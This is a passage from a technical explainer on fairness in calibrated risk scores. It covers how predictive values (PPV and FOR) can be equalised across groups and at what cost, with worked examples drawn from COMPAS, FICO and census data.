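Bayes' rule also connects this boundary to the ROC curve, because it converts each ROC point into a PPV and a FOR once the base rate π is given. Hughes uses this conversion to draw predictive curves from ROC curves. Every point on the ROC diagonal, where TPR equals FPR, maps to the single point (π, π), since PPV and FOR both equal the base rate there.

H's ROC curve joins (0, 0), (0.087, 0.667), (0.413, 0.944) and (1, 1) with straight lines. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, justify the straight lines by noting that each represents random choices between the classifiers at its ends. These random choices are the soft thresholds, so each of the three segments becomes one piece of H's PPV and FOR boundary.

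*A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* (Thomas, Kenny and colleagues, 2017) shows that all ROC points with the same PPV lie on a straight line through (0, 0), and all points with the same FOR lie on a straight line through (1, 1). The shape of each piece follows from this. The first segment of H's curve starts at (0, 0), so the PPV is constant along it, and it becomes the vertical piece. The last segment ends at (1, 1), so the FOR is constant along it, and it becomes the flat piece. The middle segment lies on a line that passes through neither corner, so both values change along it, and it becomes the arc.

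Thomas and colleagues used their lines to see whether a test for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, could meet a PPV target and a FOR target at once. They wanted a PPV of at least 0.133 and a FOR of at most 0.012 in first-time mothers, about 5% of whom develop the condition. The lines for these two targets cross where the test catches about 84% of cases and wrongly flags about 29% of the other women. The researchers judged such a test unlikely to exist and proposed two separate tests, one to identify women at high risk and one to identify women at low risk. The pair of targets lay beyond the boundary of any score they expected to find, although a score might meet either target alone.

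Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh point out that the slope of a ROC segment between two cut-offs is the likelihood ratio of a result between them. With a calibrated score, this ratio is the odds of the score divided by the odds of the base rate. H's slopes are 7.67, 0.85 and 0.09 for the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They decrease from left to right because the scores do, which makes the curve concave. Gneiting and Vogel prove that, in general, a ROC curve is concave exactly when the chance of a positive outcome never falls as the score rises.

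Raw test results can break that rule. If readings vary more in sick people than in healthy people, a very low reading may be a sign of disease, just as a very high one is. Shiu and Gatsonis show that in the usual model with two normal distributions, any difference in spread makes the predictive curve double back, so that PPV and FOR move in opposite directions over some range of cut-offs. A calibrated score never has this problem, because its values are already in order of risk.

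If the rate of positives falls where it should rise with the score, the standard repair is to pool the neighbouring values that are out of order and give them their combined rate. Gneiting and Vogel illustrate this with twelve observations at seven test values, where pooling leaves four scores: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They note that the new ROC curve is the concave hull of the old one, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) states the same result as a theorem. An analyst can therefore pool such a score and then apply the boundary formula for PPV and FOR, at least if the sample is large enough for the pooled rates to be reliable, which takes more than twelve observations.

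### Better and worse scores

At a fixed base rate, the size of the region depends only on the score. If everyone has the same score, the region is the single point (π, π). If the score is perfect, everyone scores 0 or 1, and the boundary consists of the lines p = 1 and q = 0, which meet at (1, 0). The region then fills the rectangle with opposite corners (π, π) and (1, 0), except for the edges that meet at (π, π).

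Most scores lie between these extremes, and merging score values moves them towards the useless extreme. If an agency merges H's scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the combined category covers 60% of the group and has a calibrated score of 0.30. The only breakpoint left is (0.90, 0.30), and no rule can get the FOR below 0.30. Merging 0.9 and 0.5 instead leaves only (0.729, 0.10) and caps the PPV at 0.729. Merging 0.9 and 0.1 is far worse, because it leaves only (0.557, 0.50), which is barely outside the corner.

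Splitting a score has the opposite effect. Suppose new information divides the people in H with a score of 0.5 into two halves, with true rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Labelling the top 55% positive then gives a positive predictive value of 0.87 and a false omission rate of 0.13, whereas the old score could do no better than 0.79 and 0.23 at that selection rate. The boundary keeps its old breakpoints and gains a new one between them.

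Statisticians call the finer score a *refinement* of the coarser one. DeGroot and Fienberg developed the idea for calibrated weather forecasters in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983). Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone could produce B's forecasts by randomizing A's, and the results would still be calibrated. The least refined forecaster announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, and the most refined one announces 0 or 1 and is always right. A refinement can't shrink the feasible region, because a designer can always ignore the extra detail.

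Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, prove the stronger result that, at every selection rate, a refinement has a PPV and TPR at least as high as the original score's and an FPR no higher. By the base-rate identity, its FOR is no higher either.

Many pairs of scores can't be ranked this way. Garg and colleagues measure a calibrated score's total information as 1 − 4 × the average of s(1 − s), which is 0 if every score is 0.5 and 1 if every score is 0 or 1. They compare two scores for a population with a base rate of 0.5:

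| | Values and shares | Information | Breakpoint (PPV, FOR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score A | 3/4 for 40%, 1/3 for 60% | 0.17 | (0.75, 0.33) |
| Score B | 2/3 for 75%, 0 for 25% | 0.33 | (0.67, 0) |

Score B has twice the information, but that information identifies people who are certainly negative. A lender who needs a PPV of at least 0.70 can use score A but not score B. In the plot, each score's region includes points outside the other's. This always happens between two calibrated scores with the same base rate if neither refines the other. DeGroot and Fienberg report a theorem that refinement is equivalent to second-degree stochastic dominance, a condition on the score distributions. For a fixed base rate, one score meets this condition relative to another exactly when its best PPV is at least as high at every selection rate.

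Groups with the same total information content can also have different boundaries. H and L both have an information content of 0.448, but their boundaries differ because extreme scores are more often 0.9 in H and 0.1 in L.

A calibration check won't reveal that someone has coarsened a score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and estimates risk from postcodes alone, ignoring the other information it has. Black and white applicants with the same score still default equally often, so the score passes the check. But creditworthy applicants in poor districts get the same score as their neighbours, and the bank can cite that score when it refuses them.

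Adding information back takes some care. DeGroot and Fienberg show that choosing at random between two calibrated forecasters is no better than always using the better one, and that averaging their forecasts can destroy calibration. For example, if one forecaster always correctly announces 100% or 0% and the other always announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains every time their average is 65%. Garg and colleagues instead group people by their pair of scores and assign each group its actual rate of positives. The resulting score is calibrated and refines both originals.

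The refinement has to hold within each group. Garg and colleagues construct a score that refines an earlier one across the whole population but gives every member of one group the same value, so that group's feasible region collapses to its corner.

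## Why does thresholding a calibrated score not give equal PPV and FOR?

In the running example, people with the same score have the same probability of a positive outcome whether they are in H or L. With a cut-off of 0.5 in both groups, the FOR is 0.10 in each, but the PPV is 0.729 in H and 0.66 in L. With a cut-off of 0.9, the PPV is 0.90 in each, but the FOR is 0.30 in H and 0.25 in L. Neither cut-off produces labels that satisfy sufficiency, even though the scores do.

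### One label, different mixtures of scores

The PPV is the average score of the people labelled positive. With the cut-off at 0.5, these people have scores of 0.9 or 0.5. In H, 57% of them have a score of 0.9, compared with 40% in L, so the two PPVs are averages of the same two scores with different weights. Calibration ensures that a given score means the same probability in both groups, but the weights depend on how each group's scores are distributed above the cut-off.

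The FOR is equal at this cut-off because everyone labelled negative has a score of 0.1, so their average score is 0.1 in both groups. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 makes the PPV equal instead, because everyone labelled positive now has a score of 0.9. The FOR now differs because the people labelled negative have scores of 0.5 or 0.1, and the 0.5s make up half of them in H and three-eighths in L.

A calibrated score with only two values therefore gives equal PPV and FOR across groups, since a cut-off between them puts one value in each pile. With three values, one pile has to mix two scores. With ten, as in COMPAS, most cut-offs mix scores in both piles, so both PPV and FOR can differ between groups. At ProPublica's cut-off, Black defendants had a higher PPV and a higher FOR than white defendants.

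Benger and Ligett note that thresholding can give groups different PPVs and FORs even if each score is the person's true probability of being positive. In their lending example, a positive label means that a borrower will probably repay. The most accurate rule based on calibrated FICO credit scores has a PPV of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers, and a FOR of 0.20 and 0.13, respectively.

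Thresholding preserves error-rate balance, but it can break sufficiency. If people whose true outcome is positive have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do people whose true outcome is negative, then any single cut-off gives the two groups equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Sufficiency requires that each score value imply the same probability of a positive outcome in both groups. A label combines many score values, and the groups can have different mixes of those values, so the same label can imply different probabilities.

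Turning scores calibrated within groups into labels loses different information in each group. Someone who sees only a positive label made with the 0.5 cut-off can still improve their estimate by learning whether the person belongs to H or L. Canetti and colleagues therefore reject the view, which some researchers held, that a decision-maker can ignore group membership once a score is calibrated within groups.

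The size of the gaps depends on the cut-off. Baumann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to ProPublica's data and found the best single cut-off for detaining defendants under three assumptions about costs. In each cell below, the first number is for white defendants and the second for everyone else.

| Assumption about costs | Best cut-off | PPV | FOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both errors weigh the same | 0.50 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.30, 0.34 |
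| Wrongful detention weighs ten times as much | 0.85 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.38, 0.46 |
| Wrongful release weighs ten times as much | 0.15 | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.11, 0.11 |

An auditor who checked only for equal PPV would approve this model at a cut-off of 0.85 and reject it at 0.15. It is therefore misleading to call a model fair because it meets PPV parity or FOR parity (equal FOR, even if PPV differs) without stating the cut-off.

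### A separate cut-off for each group

A designer who can use a different cut-off in each group can usually equalise either PPV or FOR, but Canetti and colleagues prove that no method works for every calibrated score. In their counterexample, everyone's score is the base rate of their group. If everyone in H scores 0.54 and everyone in L scores 0.38, the people labelled positive have an average score of 0.54 in H and 0.38 in L under any rule, so the PPVs differ. A rule that labels nobody positive in one group leaves that group's PPV undefined. The same applies to FOR.

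Canetti and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, and exclude it with a condition they call *niceness*, which requires the same score values to occur in every group. They prove that under this condition, separate soft thresholds can give all groups the same PPV, at any chosen value between the highest base rate and the top score. H and L meet the condition, so their shared PPV can be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.90.

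The proof starts from a rule that labels only the top scorers positive. The designer then lowers the cut-off gradually, using a lottery at each score value to avoid jumps. The PPV falls continuously from 0.90 to the group's base rate, so it takes every value in between. A similar argument shows that the groups can share any FOR between the lowest score and the lowest base rate, here 0.10 and 0.38. The result holds under a weaker condition than niceness. For example, if L's top score were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the groups could still share any PPV between 0.54 and 0.8.

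Separate cut-offs can treat people with the same score unequally. To give both groups a PPV of 0.80, the designer labels positive everyone with a score of 0.9, and 44% of the people with a score of 0.5 in H but only 22% of those in L. If the label grants a loan, an applicant from L with a 50% chance of repaying is half as likely to get one as an applicant from H with the same chance. Equal PPV therefore requires a stricter standard for L, which has the lower base rate and may well be the disadvantaged group.

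If the positive label is a burden, equalising PPVs across groups makes the group with the higher scores worse off. Black defendants tend to have higher COMPAS scores, so a single cut-off gives them the higher PPV. Equalising the PPVs then means calling Black defendants high risk at lower scores than white defendants. Canetti and colleagues report that doing this with the COMPAS data makes the rule more lenient for white defendants.

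Matching both PPV and FOR across groups is harder with thresholds. For any PPV below the top score, only one soft threshold gives each group that PPV, and that threshold also determines the group's FOR. At a shared PPV of 0.80, for example, the FOR is 0.243 in H and 0.227 in L. Thresholds can equalize both measures only where the boundaries of the two feasible regions meet.

Canetti and colleagues argue that thresholding sometimes cannot equalize PPV and FOR across groups, even when the scores are well behaved. In their example, both groups have a base rate of 0.5 and scores from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. One group is spread evenly over the nine scores, and the other is concentrated around 0.5.

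The base-rate identity implies that the two groups can share both a PPV and a FOR only if they have the same selection rate. But at the same selection rate, a threshold generally gives a higher PPV and a lower FOR in the evenly spread group. Labelling that group's top third positive gives a PPV of 0.80 and a FOR of 0.35. If the share of the concentrated group at each score s is proportional to 0.2 − (s − 0.5)², labelling its top third positive gives a PPV of 0.725 and a FOR of 0.39.

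They overlook an exception in their proof. Suppose the highest score in each group is 0.9, and the rule labels only people with that score positive, using a lottery among them to make the selection rates equal. The PPV is then 0.9 in both groups, and because the base rates and selection rates are equal, the FORs are equal too. With continuous scores, nobody has exactly the highest score, so the exception does not arise and the impossibility holds. Rules that are not thresholds, such as those that use coin flips, can equalize both PPV and FOR in many more cases.

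### When the best rule rejects the best candidates

Suppose a bank wants to maximize its profit and only has to satisfy PPV parity. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, the bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. A loan to someone with repayment probability s has an expected gain of 7s − 3(1 − s), which is positive when s is above 0.3. Without a fairness constraint, the bank therefore lends to everyone above 0.3.

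Under PPV parity, suppose the bank makes n loans and borrowers repay a share p of them. Its total gain is

n × (7p − 3(1 − p)) = n × (10p − 3).

The choice of borrowers affects the gain only through the number of loans, n, and their average repayment probability, p. For any shared PPV above 0.3, the bank therefore wants to make as many loans as possible in each group while keeping that average at p.

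If p is above a group's base rate, the bank has to raise the PPV above what lending to everyone would give. It does this with the fewest refusals by turning away the people least likely to repay, which is an ordinary cut-off. If p is below the base rate, the bank has to lower the PPV, and it does this with the fewest refusals by turning away the people *most* likely to repay. Baumann and colleagues call this an upper-bound threshold.

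In H, for example, lending to everyone gives a PPV of 0.54. To lower it to 0.50, the bank can refuse 10% of the group by turning down a quarter of the people who score 0.9.

Baumann and colleagues simulated three populations, each with two groups. The groups are equally large in populations 1 and 2. Population 3 has the same score distributions as population 2, but its second group is a tenth as large as its first. Each cell gives the first group's value, then the second's.

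| Population | Base rates | PPV if the cut-off is 0.3 | Who gets a loan under PPV parity | Shared PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.63 | above 0.27, above 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.39, 0.60 | 0.51, 0.63 | above 0.44, above 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.39, 0.60 | 0.51, 0.63 | above 0.37, below 0.84 | 0.56 |

In population 1, the group with the slightly lower base rate gets the more lenient cut-off, because its PPV is higher at 0.3. PPV depends on how the scores are spread above the cut-off, and the base rate is only a rough guide to that.

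In population 2, the first group has a much stricter cut-off than the second. In population 3, the first group is so much larger that the bank loses more by moving far from its preferred cut-off for that group. It therefore accepts a shared PPV of 0.56, which is below the second group's base rate, and refuses everyone in the second group whose repayment probability is above 0.84.

The score distributions in population 3 imply that the bank refuses about 12% of the second group, and that about 90% of those people would have repaid. In the first group, only about 23% of the people it refuses would have repaid. The two groups have exactly equal PPVs, but their FORs differ by about 67 percentage points.

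The bank goes to this extreme because it can choose how many loans to make. If the total number is fixed in advance, every rule with a given shared PPV earns the same amount, so the bank gains nothing by refusing its best applicants.

FOR parity gives the mirror image of this result. For a given shared FOR, the designer tries to label as many people negative as possible, provided that negative labels are worth giving on average. If the shared FOR is above a group's base rate, the best rule gives negative labels to the people with the highest probabilities.

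Even when the best rules are ordinary cut-offs, the cut-offs can differ greatly between groups. In the COMPAS data, when wrongful release weighs ten times as much as wrongful detention, the best rule under PPV parity detains white defendants with a risk above 0.27 and other defendants with a risk above 0.05. This rule detains almost all defendants who aren't white. When wrongful detention weighs ten times as much as wrongful release, the best rule under FOR parity has cut-offs of 0.98 for white defendants and 0.62 for others, and it releases almost all white defendants.

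### When ordinary cut-offs are best

*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives a condition that rules out upper-bound thresholds under PPV parity. If each false positive has weight c and each false negative has weight 1 − c, the best unconstrained rule is a cut-off at c. If the lowest group PPV at this cut-off is at least as high as the highest group base rate, every optimal rule under PPV parity is a soft threshold in each group.

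This condition always holds when c is at least as high as every base rate. A c this high is common when false positives are costly, as in lending, or when few people qualify, as in selective recruitment. In the running example with c = 0.5, the condition holds because the PPVs of 0.729 and 0.66 are both above H's base rate of 0.54. It fails if c is below 0.1, because the unconstrained rule then labels everyone positive and L's PPV is only 0.38.

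The condition is sufficient but not necessary for ordinary cut-offs to be best, as the populations of Baumann and colleagues show. Population 1 meets the condition. Populations 2 and 3 do not, because the first group's PPV of 0.51 is below the second group's base rate of 0.60, but ordinary cut-offs are still best in population 2.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that thresholds are never optimal when the condition fails and one group is large enough. Suppose the large group's PPV at c is below the small group's base rate. A threshold in the small group can't give a PPV below that base rate, so equalizing PPV with thresholds requires raising the large group's cut-off from c to a higher value t. People in the large group who score between c and t are then denied a positive label they should have.

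Suppose a share δ₂ of the large group has probabilities between c + δ₁ and t. Raising the cut-off then costs at least δ₁δ₂ per member of the large group. The proof compares thresholds with a rule that keeps the large group's cut-off at c and gives the small group an upper-bound threshold. Thresholds lose this comparison if the large group's share of the population exceeds

2/(2 + δ₁δ₂).

This bound is very conservative. For the distributions in population 3, it guarantees the result only if the larger group makes up about 99.6% of the population. In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, an upper-bound threshold already occurs when the larger group makes up about 91%.

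When the condition holds, achieving PPV parity can reduce accuracy very little. In a simulation with base rates of 0.2 and 0.6, Zeng and colleagues removed a PPV gap of 0.113, and accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. They also tested their method on celebrity photographs, with a classifier that predicts facial attributes and with men and women as the groups. Of 27 attributes, only "young" failed the condition. For "attractive", the method reduced the PPV gap from 0.169 to 0.075 and accuracy from 82.6% to 82.5%.

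### What the results assume about the scores

These papers reach different conclusions partly because they allow different kinds of scores.

| Paper | Assumption about scores | Shared PPVs it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canetti and colleagues | Finitely many values, the same in every group | Any between the highest base rate and the top score |
| Baumann and colleagues | Continuous, with people at every value from 0 to 1 in very large groups | Any between 0 and 1 |
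| Zeng and colleagues | True probabilities, continuous or with ties | Any from the highest base rate to 1 |
| Benger and Ligett | Finitely many values, which may differ between groups | Sometimes none |

Canetti and colleagues' proof that no general method exists is consistent with Baumann and colleagues' solutions. In the proof's counterexample, everyone in a group has the same score, whereas Baumann and colleagues assume that every score from 0 to 1 occurs in every group. Canetti and colleagues use only ordinary thresholds, which never give a PPV below the base rate, so their results don't include upper-bound thresholds.

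Zeng and colleagues allow ties and use a lottery at the cut-off, which is necessary when a score takes finitely many values. But their lemma that a soft threshold can reach any PPV from the base rate up to 1 is false for a score like H's, where no rule has a PPV above 0.90.

With nice finite scores, a single cut-off at the top score always gives every group the same PPV, as the cut-off of 0.9 does in H and L. But Canetti and colleagues show that for some continuous scores no single cut-off equalises PPV, even when every value from 0 to 1 occurs in both groups.

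## When can two groups share the same PPV and FOR, and at what cost?

To satisfy sufficiency, a designer must find a pair of PPV and FOR that lies in both groups' feasible regions, then give each group its own rule that achieves it.

### Where the regions overlap

Within a single group, PPV and FOR always lie on opposite sides of the base rate. Suppose H and L shared a PPV of 0.45. That is above L's base rate of 0.38, so L's FOR would be below 0.38. It is below H's base rate of 0.54, so H's FOR would be above 0.54, and the two FORs could not be equal. A shared pair therefore needs a PPV above both base rates and a FOR below both (or the reverse, if someone swaps the labels). Benger and Ligett combine this with the limits set by each group's top and bottom scores:

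higher base rate < p ≤ lower of the two top scores,

higher of the two bottom scores ≤ q < lower base rate.

For H and L, this means a PPV above 0.54 and at most 0.90, and a FOR of at least 0.10 and below 0.38.

If no PPV and FOR satisfy these limits, the two groups cannot share the same pair. For example, if nobody in L had a score above 0.5, L's PPV would be at most 0.5, while H's would be at least 0.54.

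Two groups have no achievable pair in common only when their limits contradict each other. Otherwise, a classifier can label positive a few people in L whose scores average just above 0.54, which leaves L's FOR just below 0.38. In H, it can label everyone positive except a few people whose scores average just below 0.38, which leaves H's PPV just above 0.54. With the right numbers of people, the two groups' pairs match exactly. These labels reveal little more than which group a person belongs to, so an overlap can exist without containing a useful pair.

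Taken to the extreme, this gives a rule that labels everyone in H positive and everyone in L negative. The rule formally satisfies sufficiency because the definition compares groups only on labels that both receive, and here each label occurs in only one group. Benger and Ligett call such rules degenerate.

A rule can also be degenerate in just one group. If a bank lends to nobody in L and to 77% of the people in H with a score of 0.9, the FOR is 0.38 in both groups and L has no PPV. An auditor who checked only the formal condition would have to approve this bank. Sufficiency is informative only if both groups receive both labels, and the rest of this section assumes they do.

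### Tracing the edge of the overlap

Let a false alarm cost a and a miss cost b. Under sufficiency, everyone labelled positive has the same PPV whichever group they belong to, so the two groups together behave like one group with a base rate π of 0.46. If μ is the overall selection rate, the average cost per person is

bπ + μ(a − (a + b)p).

At a fixed selection rate, a higher PPV always lowers the cost. The lowest-cost shared pair is therefore on the edge of the overlap between the two groups' achievable pairs, where the PPV can't rise any further.

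A shared pair can't have a FOR below either group's boundary, so the edge of the set of shared pairs is whichever boundary is higher at each PPV. Benger and Ligett trace this edge as follows.

1. Find the range of possible PPVs. It starts at the higher base rate and ends at the lower of the two top scores, or earlier if the boundary of the group with the higher base rate reaches the other group's base rate first.
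2. Cut this range at the breakpoints of both groups. Within each interval, each boundary has a single formula.
3. Find where the boundaries cross by setting the two formulas equal. This gives a quadratic equation, so two different curves cross at most twice in an interval.
4. Between crossings, follow the higher curve.
5. Calculate the cost at both ends of each stretch and at any point between them where its slope is zero. A second quadratic gives those points. Keep the cheapest pair.

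If the range ends at a top score, the edge also has a vertical piece there, and the upper end of that piece needs checking too.

In the example, the PPV runs from 0.54 to 0.90, with cuts at 0.66 and 0.729. In the last interval, both groups are on their arcs, and the boundaries cross where

(0.38p − 0.27)/(p − 0.66) = (0.30p − 0.19)/(p − 0.58).

Multiplying out gives p² − 1.28p + 0.39 = 0, with solutions 0.78 and 0.50. The second is outside the interval, so the only crossing is at a PPV of 0.78 and a FOR of 0.22.

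| PPV | Higher boundary | FOR on the edge of the overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.54 to 0.66 | both the same | 0.10 |
| 0.66 to 0.78 | L's arc | rises from 0.10 to 0.22 |
| 0.78 to 0.90 | H's arc | rises from 0.22 to 0.30 |
| 0.90 | vertical piece | 0.30 up to 0.38 |

At the crossing, both groups can use a soft threshold. Everyone with a score of 0.9 gets a positive label, and so do 57% of the people in H with a score of 0.5 and 29% of those in L. The two groups then have the same PPV and FOR, but their error rates still differ.

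The groups' selection rates also differ. By the base-rate identity, the gap at any shared pair is (π_H − π_L)/(p − q). At the crossing, the rule labels 57% of H and 29% of L positive, and the unrounded gap is 0.16/0.56, or about 29 percentage points.

Elsewhere on the arcs, only one group is on its own boundary. The other is inside its region, where it can't use a threshold and has to worsen a better rule, for example by deciding some cases by coin flip. Benger and Ligett also illustrate a case in which the edge of the overlap contains no ordinary threshold for either group.

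### The cheapest shared pair

Suppose a miss has a loss of 2 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Without a fairness constraint, the rule that minimizes the average loss labels people positive if their score is above 1/3, which here means a score of 0.9 or 0.5. The average loss per person is 0.25 in H, 0.27 in L, and 0.26 overall.

Neither arc has a point of zero slope within its range, so the lowest-cost shared pair is at an end of one of the stretches. From left to right, the costs at the ends are 0.41, 0.29, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.47, and the cost at the top of the vertical piece is 0.66. The best shared pair is therefore (0.66, 0.10), with a cost of 0.29.

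L already has this pair under the unconstrained rule, so nothing changes for L. H's PPV has to fall from 0.729 to 0.66. The lowest-cost way to do this is to also give a positive label to 29% of the H members who have a score of 0.1. Out of every 1,000 people in H, 86 more get a positive label, of whom about 9 are truly positive and 77 are not. The cost in H rises from 0.25 to 0.31, so the rule makes the groups equal only by making predictions worse for H.

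The price of sufficiency depends on how serious each kind of error is.

| Relative cost of errors | Cost without sufficiency | Cheapest shared pair | Cost with sufficiency | How the groups reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A miss costs twice a false alarm | 0.26 | (0.66, 0.10) | 0.29 | H also selects 29% of its 0.1s |
| Both cost the same | 0.22 | (0.78, 0.22) | 0.22 | H selects 57% of its 0.5s, L 29% |
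| A false alarm costs twice a miss | 0.25 | (0.90, 0.30) | 0.27 | L selects only 67% of its 0.9s |

In this example, sufficiency adds no expected loss when both errors are equally bad. Either label for a person with a score of 0.5 then has the same expected loss, so the designer can use lotteries among those people to match the groups. When a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the designer has to refuse a third of L's best-scoring members but can leave H's unconstrained rule unchanged.

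### Three experiments

Benger and Ligett tested their method on credit scores, COMPAS scores and census data. In each case, they looked for the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency, so misses and false alarms had equal weight.

For credit, the researchers used published statistics on FICO scores, which give the share of white and of Black borrowers in each score bin and how often the borrowers in each bin default. Here a positive outcome means the borrower does not default. The statistics contain everything the method needs, so the researchers trained no model.

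The COMPAS analysis had no official risk estimate for each of the ten grades, so it assigned each grade the reoffending rate among white and Black defendants combined. It then treated the resulting scores as calibrated within each group.

In the third experiment, which comes closest to real use, the researchers used California census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. They trained a logistic regression and sorted its predictions into 100 equal-sized bins for each sex. Each bin's score was the share of high earners among its training records. They applied their method to a held-out fifth of the data and repeated the procedure over 100 random splits.

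| | FICO | COMPAS | Census income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | white, Black | white, Black | men, women |
| PPV without the constraint | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| FOR without the constraint | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.36 | 0.17, 0.14 |
| PPV with sufficiency | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.776, 0.777 |
| FOR with sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.154, 0.155 |
| Accuracy without the constraint | 0.8819 | 0.6629 | 0.8190 |
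| Accuracy with sufficiency | 0.8676 | 0.6563 | 0.8167 |

The losses in accuracy are small. The largest is for FICO, where wrong labels rise from 118 to 132 per 1,000 people. In the other two experiments, they rise by about 7 and 2 per 1,000. The losses might be larger if one kind of error mattered more than the other, as it usually does in lending and criminal justice. The running example has a loss only when the two kinds of error are weighted differently.

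Overall accuracy also does not show which group bears the loss. In the FICO experiment, the lender still uses a threshold for Black applicants, but a stricter one. Their PPV rises from 0.79 to 0.91 because the lender now refuses some who are more likely than not to repay.

In the COMPAS experiment, the best rule labels Black defendants high risk at scores of 5 or more, a lower cut-off than without the constraint. It therefore labels some Black defendants high risk even though their estimated chance of reoffending is below one half. In both experiments, requiring sufficiency moves the cut-off against the Black group. White people don't benefit either, because their FOR rises in both experiments, while their PPV hardly changes for FICO and falls for COMPAS.

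The COMPAS result only illustrates the method, because pooling the two groups assumes the calibration that the method requires. For Black defendants with a cut-off of 5, the pooled scores imply a PPV of 0.645 and a FOR of 0.335. ProPublica's counts, for a slightly different set of defendants, give 0.630 and 0.350. The census experiment is better evidence because the researchers measured PPV and FOR from actual outcomes for held-out people. The average gap between men and women fell from 3.6 to 0.5 percentage points for PPV, and from 3.3 to 0.4 for FOR.

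### Scores that are only roughly calibrated

Gaps remained in the census experiment because the scores were only approximately calibrated on the held-out people. Benger and Ligett prove that if scores are off by at most ε, the two groups' PPVs can differ by at most 2ε, because each group's PPV shifts by at most ε and the shifts can go in opposite directions. The same bound holds for the FORs.

This guarantee is fairly weak when the original gaps are small. If the COMPAS scores were off by up to 0.03, the bound would still allow gaps of six points after the correction, which is at least as large as the gaps at ProPublica's cut-off.

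In practice, the gaps tend to be well below the bound because errors at different scores partly cancel out. The researchers tested this on an artificial population by randomly shifting its scores by up to 0.01, then 0.02, and so on up to 0.10, with 100 trials for each size. The gaps were typically much smaller than 2ε, and accuracy stayed close to the optimum of 0.724. They also repeated the census experiment with less calibration data. The gaps in PPV and FOR usually stayed below one percentage point as long as they kept at least a tenth of that data.

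### Unfairness within a group

Baumann and colleagues object that sufficiency produces fairness between groups by treating people unfairly within them. They call a rule fair within a group if everyone it labels positive is more likely to be positive than anyone it labels negative. A bank would break this condition by refusing one applicant and lending to another from the same group who is less likely to repay. Zeng and colleagues also regard selecting the most qualified people in each group as a minimal requirement.

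Baumann and colleagues prove that, in all but one of the groups, the best rule under sufficiency doesn't keep people in order of score. This is because the chosen pair of PPV and FOR usually lies on the boundary of only one group's achievable region. It lies inside every other group's region, where no rule can keep people in order of score.

Suppose a regulator requires a PPV of at least 0.70 in both groups, and a miss still costs twice as much as a false alarm. The shared pair with the lowest cost is (0.70, 0.167), at a cost of 0.315. L can reach it with a soft threshold. In H, 70% of members have to be labelled positive. Exactly 70% have a score of 0.9 or 0.5, but labelling those people positive would give a PPV of 0.729 and a FOR of 0.10, which is better than L can do. The designer therefore has to make H's labels less accurate on purpose. If the designer does this by swapping labels at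 random, 32 of every 1,000 people in H lose their positive label despite a score of 0.9 or 0.5, and 32 with a score of 0.1 gain one.

The theorem has exceptions where the two boundaries cross, because both groups can use a threshold there. Baumann and colleagues mention this case but treat it as a rare coincidence. For the best rule, it may be less rare than they suggest, because a crossing is an outward-pointing corner of the overlap, and the best pair is often at a corner.

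Their proof also assumes continuous scores with people at every value. When scores are coarse and both groups have the same top or bottom score, the boundaries can coincide along their straight segments. All three lowest-cost pairs in the cost table above are exceptions of one kind or the other, and at each of them a lottery chooses only among people with the same score.

A designer can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by accepting a higher average cost. In the regulator example, moving to the crossing at (0.78, 0.22) keeps both groups in order of score but raises the average cost from 0.315 to 0.346. The problem also occurs at the FICO and COMPAS optima, where the Black group has a threshold but the white group has a rule that passes over some people in favour of others with lower scores.

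Other constraints can also change the order of people within a group. In *Within-group fairness*, Kim, Yu and Kim (2023) compare a model trained with a fairness constraint to the best model without one. They object if the constraint turns some rejections into acceptances and some acceptances into rejections within the same group. In their example, a college accepts one woman and rejects another, and a constraint meant to help women reverses the two decisions.

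They add a penalty for such reversals during training, and report that the penalty makes reversals less common without sacrificing accuracy or fairness between groups. But their constraints apply to selection rates and error rates. When sufficiency is required and the scores are fixed, no penalty can remove the reversals at a pair of PPV and FOR inside a group's region.

Baumann (2025) argues more broadly in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that some constraints intended to improve fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off, which raises the question of whether those constraints are appropriate.

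### Is a lottery unfair?

One reply is that fairness within a group should depend on people's chances before the lottery, not on who wins it. With the coin mixture, a person with a higher score never has a lower chance of a positive label. Baumann and colleagues first describe their condition as giving people with a higher probability a higher chance of selection, but they formally define it by comparing final labels.

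Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, offer a philosophical basis for this reply. They draw on John Broome, who argued that when only some of the people with a claim to something can receive it, a lottery that gives stronger claims better odds can be fairer than always choosing the strongest claims. Broome reasoned that if two equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim can't plausibly deserve no chance at all.

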